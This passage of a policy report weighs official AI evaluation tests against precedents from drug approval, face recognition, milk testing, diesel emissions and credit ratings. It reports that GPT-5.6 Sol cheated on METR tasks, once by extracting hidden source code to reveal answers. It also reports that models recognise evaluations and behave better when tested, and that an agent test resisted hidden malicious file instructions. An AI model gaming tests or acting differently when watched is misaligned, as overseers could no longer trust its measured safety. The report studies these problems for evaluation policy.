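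Azoulay and colleagues defined a small field around each paper that a star scientist's laboratory had published in the five years before the scientist's death. An algorithm selected the articles closest to that paper in subject, ignoring who had written or cited them. For example, the field around a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, from the laboratory of the biologist Ira Herskowitz, contains 72 other articles. For comparison, they defined fields around papers by living scientists of similar age, chosen from the same journal and year and with similar numbers of authors and citations. They compared 3,076 fields that had lost a star scientist with 31,142 that had not.

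After a star's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison fields (95% range: 11% to 29%), while papers by everybody else rose by 8.6% (about 3% to 15%). Total output hardly changed, but more of it came from newcomers. The number of papers by non-collaborators among the most-cited 1% of all biomedical papers rose by about 38%. The newcomers worked on central topics in the field but drew mostly on research from outside it.

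Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that star scientists had kept outsiders away by controlling funding or journals. Fewer than 1% of the stars sat on an NIH grant review panel. It seems more likely that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. But fewer newcomers arrived when the star's collaborators held positions that let them limit access to funding or publication.

The main threat to this inference is that a star's long illness might affect a field before the death, but the results were similar for the 41% of stars who died suddenly, and the fields showed no unusual change beforehand. A more difficult problem is that citations measure influence rather than truth, so they can't show whether the newcomers' ideas were better or just new.

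Even if a regulator refuses to name an official AI test, one prominent laboratory's test may dominate, and outsiders may be reluctant to criticise it. The harm from an official test is therefore the additional discouragement of criticism it causes, which may be less than the difference between a closed field and an ideally open one.

### Deaths from South Africa's delay

Unlike studies that count papers, one study of South Africa measured harm to the public. President Thabo Mbeki's government disputed that HIV causes AIDS and delayed the use of antiretroviral drugs. The government restricted treatment rather than research, but the case shows how harmful a wrong official position on a scientific question can be.

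Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, compared the number of people who received the drugs between 2000 and 2005 with the number a feasible programme could have reached. In simplified form, they calculated

lost years of life = (feasible patients − actual patients) × years gained per patient

They estimated that the delay led to the loss of more than 330,000 lives, or about 2.2 million years of life. That is roughly 6.7 years per person, because the drugs of the time prolonged life but did not cure the disease. They also estimated that 35,000 babies were born with HIV because the government failed to give mothers nevirapine, a drug that reduces transmission at birth, and that these infections led to the loss of another 1.6 million years of life.

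We can't observe what would have happened in South Africa under a different policy, so the result depends heavily on how many patients a feasible programme is assumed to have reached. If it would have reached 50% and the real one reached 25%, the loss is 25 percentage points. Lowering the first figure to 40% cuts the loss by two-fifths, to 15 points. For infants, the news site aidsmap reports that a feasible programme would have prevented 18,000 infections if it had reached 40% of mothers, and 44,000 if it had reached 70%.

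The researchers said they deliberately chose very conservative assumptions and tested others (Harvard School of Public Health, 2008). Namibia and Botswana, poorer or smaller neighbours that also had severe epidemics, reached more than 70% of mothers. South Africa's government also declined free nevirapine and international grants, so cost alone can't explain the delay.

Nicoli Nattrass, a South African economist, instead compared the country with the Western Cape, a province that had defied national policy and offered the drugs. According to the campaign site AIDSTruth, she estimated that matching the province's rates nationally would have prevented about 343,000 deaths and 171,000 infections between 1999 and 2007. The two death estimates are almost identical, but hers covers more years, so part of the agreement is accidental. The Western Cape was also richer than most provinces and had less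 HIV, so others might not have matched it. The delay still very likely caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths, although the exact number is uncertain.

### What scientists say about their own caution

Unlike publication counts, surveys can identify scientists who drop an idea before applying for a grant. In *The Chilling Effect* (2008), the sociologist Joanna Kempner studied researchers whose grants had come under political scrutiny. Some had removed controversial words from their applications or dropped whole topics from their research.

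Politicians had singled out these researchers' grants, so such caution was probably less common among scientists in general. The people who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 200 scientists receive a questionnaire, 100 reply, and 50 of those report censoring themselves. The true share among all 200 could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, depending on how many of the others did the same. Scientists who left research may never receive the questionnaire.

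Open online polls are worse in this respect, because anyone who feels strongly can take part. Such a poll can show that a policy alarms many scientists, but not what proportion of scientists it alarms or how many will change their work because of it.

Survey answers may be unreliable even if the sample is perfect. Some scientists exaggerate their caution to protest against a policy, while others are ashamed to admit it. A list experiment reduces this problem. Researchers give half the sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus "I dropped a topic for political reasons". They ask each person only how many are true. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, the difference suggests that 30% dropped a topic, and nobody has to admit it individually. But the method needs large samples and doesn't correct for people who never reply.

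A scientist who renames a project without dropping its topic may do exactly the same research, but anyone who counts papers by keyword will record a decline. The order to write "Super Intelligence" in federal documents could create the same false decline in work on "artificial intelligence". Furman and colleagues partly avoided this problem by following citations, though they warned that scientists might also change what they cite to avoid attention.

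### How far the findings apply to AI evaluation

These studies are most useful for predicting the effects of limits on public money, and least useful for predicting the effects of rules about which test results count. The stem-cell policy and the Dickey Amendment governed what federal agencies could fund. Neither made a single method the only accepted one, whereas Executive Order 14409 accepts only the NSA director's finding.

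Limits on federal grants would probably reduce the total amount of AI evaluation less than they reduced stem-cell research, because AI developers pay for much of the evaluation themselves. But the limits would mostly affect academics with no other source of money, who are among the evaluators least dependent on developers. As with stem-cell research, the total could recover while the mix of people doing the work changed for the worse.

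With enough private money, a stem-cell laboratory could create new cell lines, but an outside AI evaluator can rarely build a model as capable as the leading developers' and needs their permission to examine theirs closely. Foreign institutes can help when developers give them access, but they cannot repeat a classified American test. US stem-cell research took about three years to begin recovering, and AI developers may release several generations of models in that time.

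The damage would also be harder to measure. Companies often keep their evaluations private, so a fall in publications could mean that they had stopped testing or only that they had stopped publishing. Azoulay and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem because they could not systematically identify scientists in industry or abroad.

A researcher could still copy the design of the stem-cell study by comparing papers by American and British authors before and after the June 2026 order. She could count papers on testing models for cyber capabilities, which the order covers, and for something it doesn't cover, such as persuasion. But rapid progress in cyber capabilities probably helped prompt the order, and it would also attract researchers to the subject. The number of papers on cyber tests might therefore keep increasing even if the order discouraged some work, so the count alone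 would not be enough to detect that effect.

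## Official tests in other fields that worked and that were gamed

Official tests of medicines, face-recognition software, milk, cars and bonds have been in use for decades, long enough to compare their results with what happened afterwards. Two of these tests mostly worked, but the other three failed on a large scale while products continued to pass.

### Proof that a medicine works

From 1938, American drug companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Congress changed this in October 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects around the world. The new law required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. A controlled trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. Without the comparison, a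 doctor may credit the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

The law also made the FDA re-examine the drugs it had approved for safety alone, about 4,000 of which were still on sale. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, 30 six-member expert panels judged some 3,400 formulations between 1966 and 1969 and found only 12% effective for everything their makers claimed. The agency then gathered more data, arranged new trials and fought companies in court. By 1984 it had concluded that about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective. Some of that third may have worked, since "ineffective" here meant that nobody had produced adequate evidence. But doctors had prescribed drugs from this period for years without identifying which ones worked.

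The review was thorough but very slow. The FDA's web page *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision from May 2026 on hormone combinations whose case file dates from the 1970s. A few cases are still open, and those drugs may stay on the market until the agency decides.

### Fewer new drugs

The 1962 law also had a downside. Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a formula nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman used data from before 1962 to fit an equation that predicted new drugs from the size of the market and the number of drugs already available. It predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the entire fall to the law. According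 to Seidman's summary in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Peltzman estimated that consumers saved roughly $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but lost $350 million to $450 million a year through missing drugs, missing information and weaker competition.

Peltzman's method attributes to the law the effects of anything else that changed after 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list several possible causes: thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, safety testing had become more elaborate, and researchers may have used up the easier discoveries. All of this also applied in Britain, which did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell by a factor of 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. Dividing 5.9 by 2.8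 leaves a factor of about 2.1 that the shared causes do not explain.

Their fuller estimates similarly suggest that regulation raised the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and accounted for more than a third of the total increase. The true effect could be larger, because British companies also sold to Americans and had to meet the American rules. It could also be smaller, because the British figures before 1962 cover only two years.

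How much patients lost depends on what the missing drugs would have done. Demand for new drugs before 1962 hardly fell once doctors had used them for four years, and Peltzman inferred that few of them were useless. But Seidman points out that a doctor learns little from experience without large controlled experiments, so steady demand is poor evidence that a drug works. Peltzman also consulted ratings by hospitals, state agencies and the American Medical Association, which put the share of ineffective new chemical entities below 10%. The FDA's figure of a third covers a wider group of products, including many combinations of old ingredients. The law therefore probably removed many useless products and delayed or prevented some useful ones. Peltzman's estimate of a net loss is much less certain than either effect.

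### From two trials to one

The FDA long read the 1962 law as normally requiring two successful trials, though since 1997 it has been able to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as results from a related disease. In February 2026, senior officials Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial would become the normal requirement. They acknowledge that an inert substance passes one trial by luck about 250 times in 10,000 and two trials about 6 times. But they argue that scientists now know much more about how a drug acts before the final trial begins, and that a second trial adds little if both share a bad design.

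As with a second test for AI models, the value of a second drug trial depends on how many of the candidates work. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach their final trials, 100 of them work, and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. If the agency requires one trial, it approves 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones, so a fifth of its approvals are mistakes. If it requires two, it approves 81 working drugs and probably no useless ones. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs work, fewer than 3% of approvals after one trial are mistakes, and a second trial mostly delays approvals and rejects good drugs.

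The FDA's draft guidance of June 2026 follows the same reasoning. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that the agency may want stronger statistical evidence for a drug that seemed unlikely to work, and may accept weaker evidence where other findings support the drug. The agency took comments on the draft until 22 September. Its officials had announced the change in a medical journal four months before publishing the draft. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA leaders raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the change.

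### A public test of face recognition

NIST, the US standards institute, has tested face-recognition software since 1999. Developers from any country can submit an algorithm for free, though no more than once every four months. NIST runs every algorithm on the same photographs, which the developers cannot see, and publishes the results with the developers' names. In the terms used earlier, this test is only "recognised", because nobody has to take it. Even so, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that more than 350 algorithms have been submitted to NIST's main matching test.

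Face recognition software scores how similar two photographs are and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. It can miss a match between two pictures of the same person or falsely match two different people. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) measured both errors for 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. Rates of missed matches usually differed between demographic groups by a factor of less than three, while rates of false matches often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good-quality photographs, false matches were most common for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, so the faces themselves do not make the gap inevitable.

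Owners of face-recognition systems normally set one threshold for everybody. If a security gate lets through one impostor in 100,000 from one group, and the false-match rate is 100 times higher for another group, it lets through one in 1,000 from that second group. Many academic studies had missed this because they held the false-match rate constant and compared only missed matches. Outside research still helped to improve the official test, since Grother and colleagues cite earlier studies of demographic differences as a reason for doing their own.

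NIST's results let buyers compare products that companies had previously described in their own terms. Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching large databases had no detectable difference in false matches between groups, so buyers could ask for one of those. NIST still publishes each algorithm's best and worst error rates by region of birth. NIST also reported in 2018 that the share of database searches that failed had fallen from 4% in 2014 to 0.2%. Much of that improvement came from a new kind of neural network and would probably have happened without the test.

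NIST acknowledges that developers may submit prototypes they never sell, and that the test photographs may be better than those from a customer's cameras. Grother and colleagues therefore advise owners to measure the accuracy of their own system on their own images. The test also does not cover what people do with a match, so a low error rate does not rule out a wrongful arrest.

### Nitrogen in milk

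Dairies pay for milk partly by its protein content, and measuring protein also helps them detect added water. The usual test, which the Danish chemist Johan Kjeldahl published in 1883, measures nitrogen instead of protein. Milk protein is about 15.7% nitrogen, so the analyst multiplies the weight of nitrogen by 6.38 to estimate the weight of protein. The estimate is accurate as long as nearly all the nitrogen comes from protein.

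Melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, is about 67% nitrogen. One gram of it therefore reads as

0.666 × 6.38 = 4.25 grams of protein

Suppose a trader adds a quarter of a litre of water to a litre of milk that contains 32 grams of protein. The mixture contains 25.6 grams of protein per litre. To bring the reading back to 32, he needs another 8 grams of apparent protein, which takes less than 2 grams of melamine.

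Chinese milk traders did this on a large scale. In September 2008 the dairy company Sanlu recalled its infant formula after babies developed kidney stones. The health ministry eventually counted about 294,000 affected infants and linked six deaths to the formula. Inspectors found melamine in the formula of 22 companies. The government had exempted Sanlu from routine inspection, as it did other well-regarded brands. It abolished this exemption for food in the same month as the recall.

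Regulators had a warning about melamine in 2007, when it was found in Chinese wheat gluten that had poisoned many American cats and dogs. There, too, it had been used to raise the protein reading. Sanlu had received complaints about its formula by the end of that year. It told local officials about the contamination in early August 2008, but they did not report it to higher authorities for more than a month.

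China then set limits on melamine in food and issued standard methods for detecting it, which separate the chemicals in a sample and identify each one. In 2010, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international food-standards body, adopted a limit of 1 milligram per kilogram of powdered infant formula. The nitrogen test remained in use alongside the melamine tests, but a trader could switch to another nitrogen-rich chemical that a melamine test would not detect.

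Chemists already had a more general remedy, which was to add an acid that makes the protein clump together and then measure the nitrogen in the clumps alone. This excludes dissolved chemicals such as melamine and urea. American milk-pricing rules had used this "true protein" measure since 2000. In 2010, China also reduced the temptation to cheat by lowering the minimum protein content of raw milk from 2.95% to 2.8%, though critics accused the dairy industry of writing the new standard for its own benefit.

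### Diesel cars that recognised the test

For years, a new European car model had to pass an emissions test on rollers in a laboratory, following a 20-minute pattern of speeds that every manufacturer knew. They could legally tune a car to this pattern. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that real fuel consumption exceeded the official figure by about 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015.

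Nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, were a worse problem. Between 2000 and 2014 the EU cut the limit for diesel cars from 500 to 80 milligrams per kilometre, but emissions on the road fell much less. The European Commission's own research centre found the gap in 2011 by putting portable instruments in cars. The cars stayed on sale because only the laboratory result counted for approval.

The fraud came to light in the United States. The ICCT paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on the road, and they published the results in 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests in California. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit on the road, so neither faulty instruments nor the limits of diesel technology could explain the Volkswagen results. American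 regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year and refused to certify its next diesel models. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software recognised tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, a crude form of evaluation awareness, and turned the emission controls down at other times. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

From September 2017 the EU added a road test for new models. A driver takes the car through town, country and motorway traffic for 90 to 120 minutes, which gives software no fixed pattern to recognise. At first, the EU let cars emit 2.1 times the limit in this test, or 168 milligrams, to allow for measurement error and give manufacturers time. This was close to the previous laboratory limit of 180, but cars now had to meet it in traffic. Roadside sensors have since recorded much lower emissions from diesel models approved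 under the road test.

The EU also changed who could test cars. Manufacturers had been able to seek approval in any member state, valid in all the others, and they paid the laboratory that did the testing. They still pay for approval tests, but accredited independent laboratories may now test cars already on the road. Since 2020 the Commission has also been able to test cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

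### Official standing for credit-rating agencies

A government can give official standing to an evaluator instead of a test. Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against bonds that "nationally recognized" agencies had rated highly. The SEC did not publish criteria for recognition, and by 2000 mergers had left only Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Other regulators used the same label in their rules for banks and money-market funds. Many investors then needed their bonds to have a high rating from one of these agencies, whatever they thought of its judgement.

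From the 1970s, bond sellers rather than buyers usually paid for ratings. A bank packaging home loans into securities could consult several agencies and hire the most lenient, which is test shopping. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if sellers had shopped around.

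The agencies' models also underestimated how often loans fail together. Suppose a security is backed by ten bonds, each with a 5% chance of default, and its safest slice loses money only if at least three default. The chance of a loss is about 1.2% if the defaults are independent, but 5% if the bonds all default together. House prices fell across most of the United States from 2006, and many mortgages defaulted together. The official inquiry into the crisis reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

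The inquiry's majority considered the agencies essential to the crisis. Their official standing probably doesn't fully explain their errors. They had the same status and were paid the same way when they rated ordinary company bonds, but they did much better there, where they had decades of experience. Official standing probably did more to spread the errors than to cause them, because regulators had built the ratings into so many rules.

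In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and write their own standards of creditworthiness. Finding a substitute for each reference was difficult, and the SEC was still removing some references in 2023. Private contracts continue to use ratings, and the same three rating agencies still issue more than nine-tenths of all ratings. The Senate had also voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new mortgage security, so that sellers could not choose one themselves. Congress reduced this proposal to a study, and the SEC did not adopt it.

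### Four features compared

This section covers these cases because they are well documented, and they are not a representative sample of official tests. Much of the evidence for the two tests that worked comes from the agencies that ran them. The table compares the cases on features that might explain their outcomes.

| Test | Did it measure the harm itself? | Could outsiders run another test? | Who paid? | How did the method change? |
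|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Mostly | Yes, at high cost | The company | New laws and public drafts |
| Face recognition | Error rates, but not their consequences | Yes, with other photographs | The government | Continuously |
| Milk protein | No, only nitrogen | Yes | Dairies and the government | After the poisoning |
| Diesel emissions | The right gas, in unrealistic driving | Yes, with portable instruments | The carmaker | After the scandal |
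| Credit ratings | No, they were forecasts | Rarely, for lack of loan data | The seller | After the crisis |

Letting companies choose their evaluators seems to have done more damage than having them pay for the evaluation. Carmakers and bond sellers could choose who judged them, but a company that the FDA refuses cannot take its drug to a more lenient American agency. Drug companies also pay for their own trials and, since 1992, have paid fees that support the FDA's reviews, so payment alone cannot explain the failures.

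Outside testing also needs someone with the power to act on the results. In the diesel case, American regulators had that power but European officials did not.

The milk and diesel tests both measured a proxy for the harm. Each proxy worked until people who knew the method found it cheaper to improve the reading than the product. But the three failed tests were also revised only after a disaster, so five cases are too few to separate the effect of a poor measure from the effect of slow revision.

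Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that drug approval is a poor model for AI because a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are measurable, while a language model can meet an almost unlimited range of inputs. He concludes that official approval would give false reassurance. The contrast is real but overstated, because drugs can also have unforeseen risks, as thalidomide did for unborn children. Regulators can also keep monitoring a product after approving it, as the FDA does with drugs.

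## Experiments on whether AI evaluation is settled enough to rule on

Before a government gives a test official standing, it needs to know how much the result depends on choices the tester makes. Several groups have examined this by evaluating the same AI model with different methods. Some of the differences they found could move a model across a legal threshold.

### One model with three time horizons

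In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled software work. It uses the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is how long a skilled person needs, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours.

As METR (2026) explained in March, the test suite has about 230 tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. A model usually attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which amounts to

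odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^β

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and β at 0.6, a model succeeds at about 70% of three-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks.

Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

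METR normally scores such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards the attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours.

The three rules make different assumptions about what Sol would have done if it had worked honestly, which nobody observed. Moderate differences in the pass rate also produce large differences in the horizon, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. Three succeed honestly, three fail and four involve cheating. The pass rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. With β at 0.6, curves through these rates give horizons of about 4, 16 and 66 hours.

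METR doesn't regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement. The lowest depends on how much of the cheating METR detected, and the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest figure is far longer than any task in the suite, none of which exceeds 30 hours.

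METR nonetheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A safety claim can therefore be better supported than the headline number is, but this one rested partly on evidence from the developer. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that drew on its confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

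Even without cheating, the horizon depends on the choice of tasks and curve. METR's March analysis put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes using all the tasks, and at 7 hours 11 minutes using only the tasks METR had never published. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, so METR suspects that a few tasks have a large influence on the estimate. Using other reasonable curves changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.5.

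METR also tried replacing Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect ones. This lowered the model's horizon from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper. A regulator would struggle to defend a legal threshold if a model could drop below it by doing better on short tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

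### The same puzzles with a better memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same hidden puzzles.

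The Standard harness is identical for every developer, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long records. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best result without it. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

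OpenAI had complained about the harness before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official version discarded a model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game repeatedly. When OpenAI's staff changed both settings, Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends these settings because its own products use them. ARC Prize defends a common interface as the fair way to compare developers, and thinks a future general AI should manage without special help.

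Both positions are reasonable. A buyer who wants to compare companies needs the common harness, but a regulator who wants to know the most a model can do needs the stronger one, since a criminal has no reason to switch off the model's memory. OpenAI gains from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra confirmed that the effect is large.

ARC Prize now publishes both figures with labels, but people who repeat them may drop the labels. The technology news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

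### Coding tests with faulty answer keys

A benchmark can also mark correct work as wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real software projects. The model reads a bug description and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, while others checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

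The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure improvement. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could also recite details of some problems or solutions, which meant it had seen them in training.

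OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, also began tracking this test because it gave a clearer signal, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro as well, using an automated filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that researchers working with AI agents classed 200 of these as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while teams of five engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

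Some tests in SWE-bench Pro were too strict and rejected good solutions, while others were too weak and accepted incomplete fixes. The best model had scored 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied answers from the projects' edit histories.

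OpenAI has a conflict of interest when it audits tests of its own products. But it had created SWE-bench Verified and endorsed SWE-bench Pro, so it was admitting its own mistakes. If a legislature had followed OpenAI's advice in February and required SWE-bench Pro, the requirement would still have been law after OpenAI withdrew that advice.

Esposito and Zhang offer a formal account of why fixed tests wear out. In Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a score has three parts:

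score = true quality + bias + noise / *B*

*B* stands for the benchmark's validity. A task is most informative about the leading AI models when its difficulty is close to their ability, so *B* falls as those models master more of the tasks. If *B* halves, the noise in the scores doubles. Training on the questions lowers *B* further and can add bias that rerunning the test won't remove. New questions also become more expensive, because fewer experts can write ones that the best AI models fail. These relationships are assumptions of the mathematical model rather than findings, and the evidence on the cost of experts comes from a company that supplies experts.

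Faults are common across the field. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models, so for most of them a reader can't tell whether a difference between two scores could be due to chance. About half of the benchmarks' definitions of what they measured were contested. Two tests of "reasoning" may therefore disagree because their designers define the word differently, and more careful scoring would not settle which is right.

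### Joint tests by national institutes

Government institutes have looked for the same problems by testing together. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) dates the first two joint exercises to November 2024 and February 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the February exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. A third exercise, published in July 2025, covered agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the full report on the third exercise and stresses that the institutes were studying methods more than scores.

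One part of the third exercise tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Two models acted as agents, two others judged their behaviour, and people then checked the verdicts. If the user asked for something malicious, the agent passed by refusing. If the user made an ordinary request but a file contained a hidden malicious instruction, the agent had to ignore that instruction and failed if it refused the whole request.

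A model that refuses everything would pass only the malicious tasks, so its "safety" score would equal the share of tasks that are malicious. For some ordinary requests, an agent also failed if it couldn't operate the tools, so an incompetent agent would look unsafe. Both scoring rules are defensible, but an official score would need to separate refusals and failures to use the tools from harmful acts.

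The exercise also measured how often the judging models disagreed with human annotators. The annotators could see the judges' verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree and so made the judges look more reliable. In the cyber part, the institutes examined the effects of prompt wording and of bugs in the simulated computers, both of which an official protocol would have to control.

Nine institutes took part in the third exercise, but they did not produce nine independent measurements. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests, and France and South Korea ran variations. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks but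 has no documented role in running the models. They found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. The United States, the network's tenth member, does not appear among the third exercise's participants.

So if all the institutes endorse a result, they may be relying on the same few runs. Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing power, data or model access had at most partial independence. A country can contribute to an official international method and still be unable to check it.

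### Models that recognise a test

Language models, like Volkswagen's emissions software, can recognise a test. They do so from the text they are given. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 50%. The best model scored 83%, and a group of people scored 92%.

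Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that the rate at which o3 secretly broke rules in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% after they trained it not to. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested. When the researchers removed this reasoning, the model broke rules more often, so they could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement.

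By February 2026, the problem had stopped an evaluation. When Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments, according to Anthropic's report on the model. METR also noticed Sol reasoning about its test environment, but did not publish how often this happened.

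A model can score better on an official test just by getting better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The test then shows misbehaviour in 2% of cases. If the next version recognises 95% of tests but behaves no better in real use, the measured rate falls to 0.5%.

A fixed, published test is easier for models to recognize as a test, since later models may be trained on text about it. Evaluators can write new scenarios or build them from records of real use, but this makes results harder to compare. Keeping a test secret, as the American government does with its classified cyber test, prevents a model from learning the questions in advance, but the model may still detect that a scenario looks artificial.

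A model's awareness that it is being tested mostly undermines reassuring results, since the model may be behaving better than usual or deliberately performing worse. It casts less doubt on a model's success at a difficult test, because knowing about the test doesn't give the model the skill to pass it.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Different kinds of tests can also give conflicting results about the same danger. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of written questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues tested people without expertise on written and computer-based biology tasks. Those who could use language models were 4.2 times as accurate as those who could not (95% range 2.6 to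 6.9).

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled a procedure for producing a virus. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who belonged to which group.

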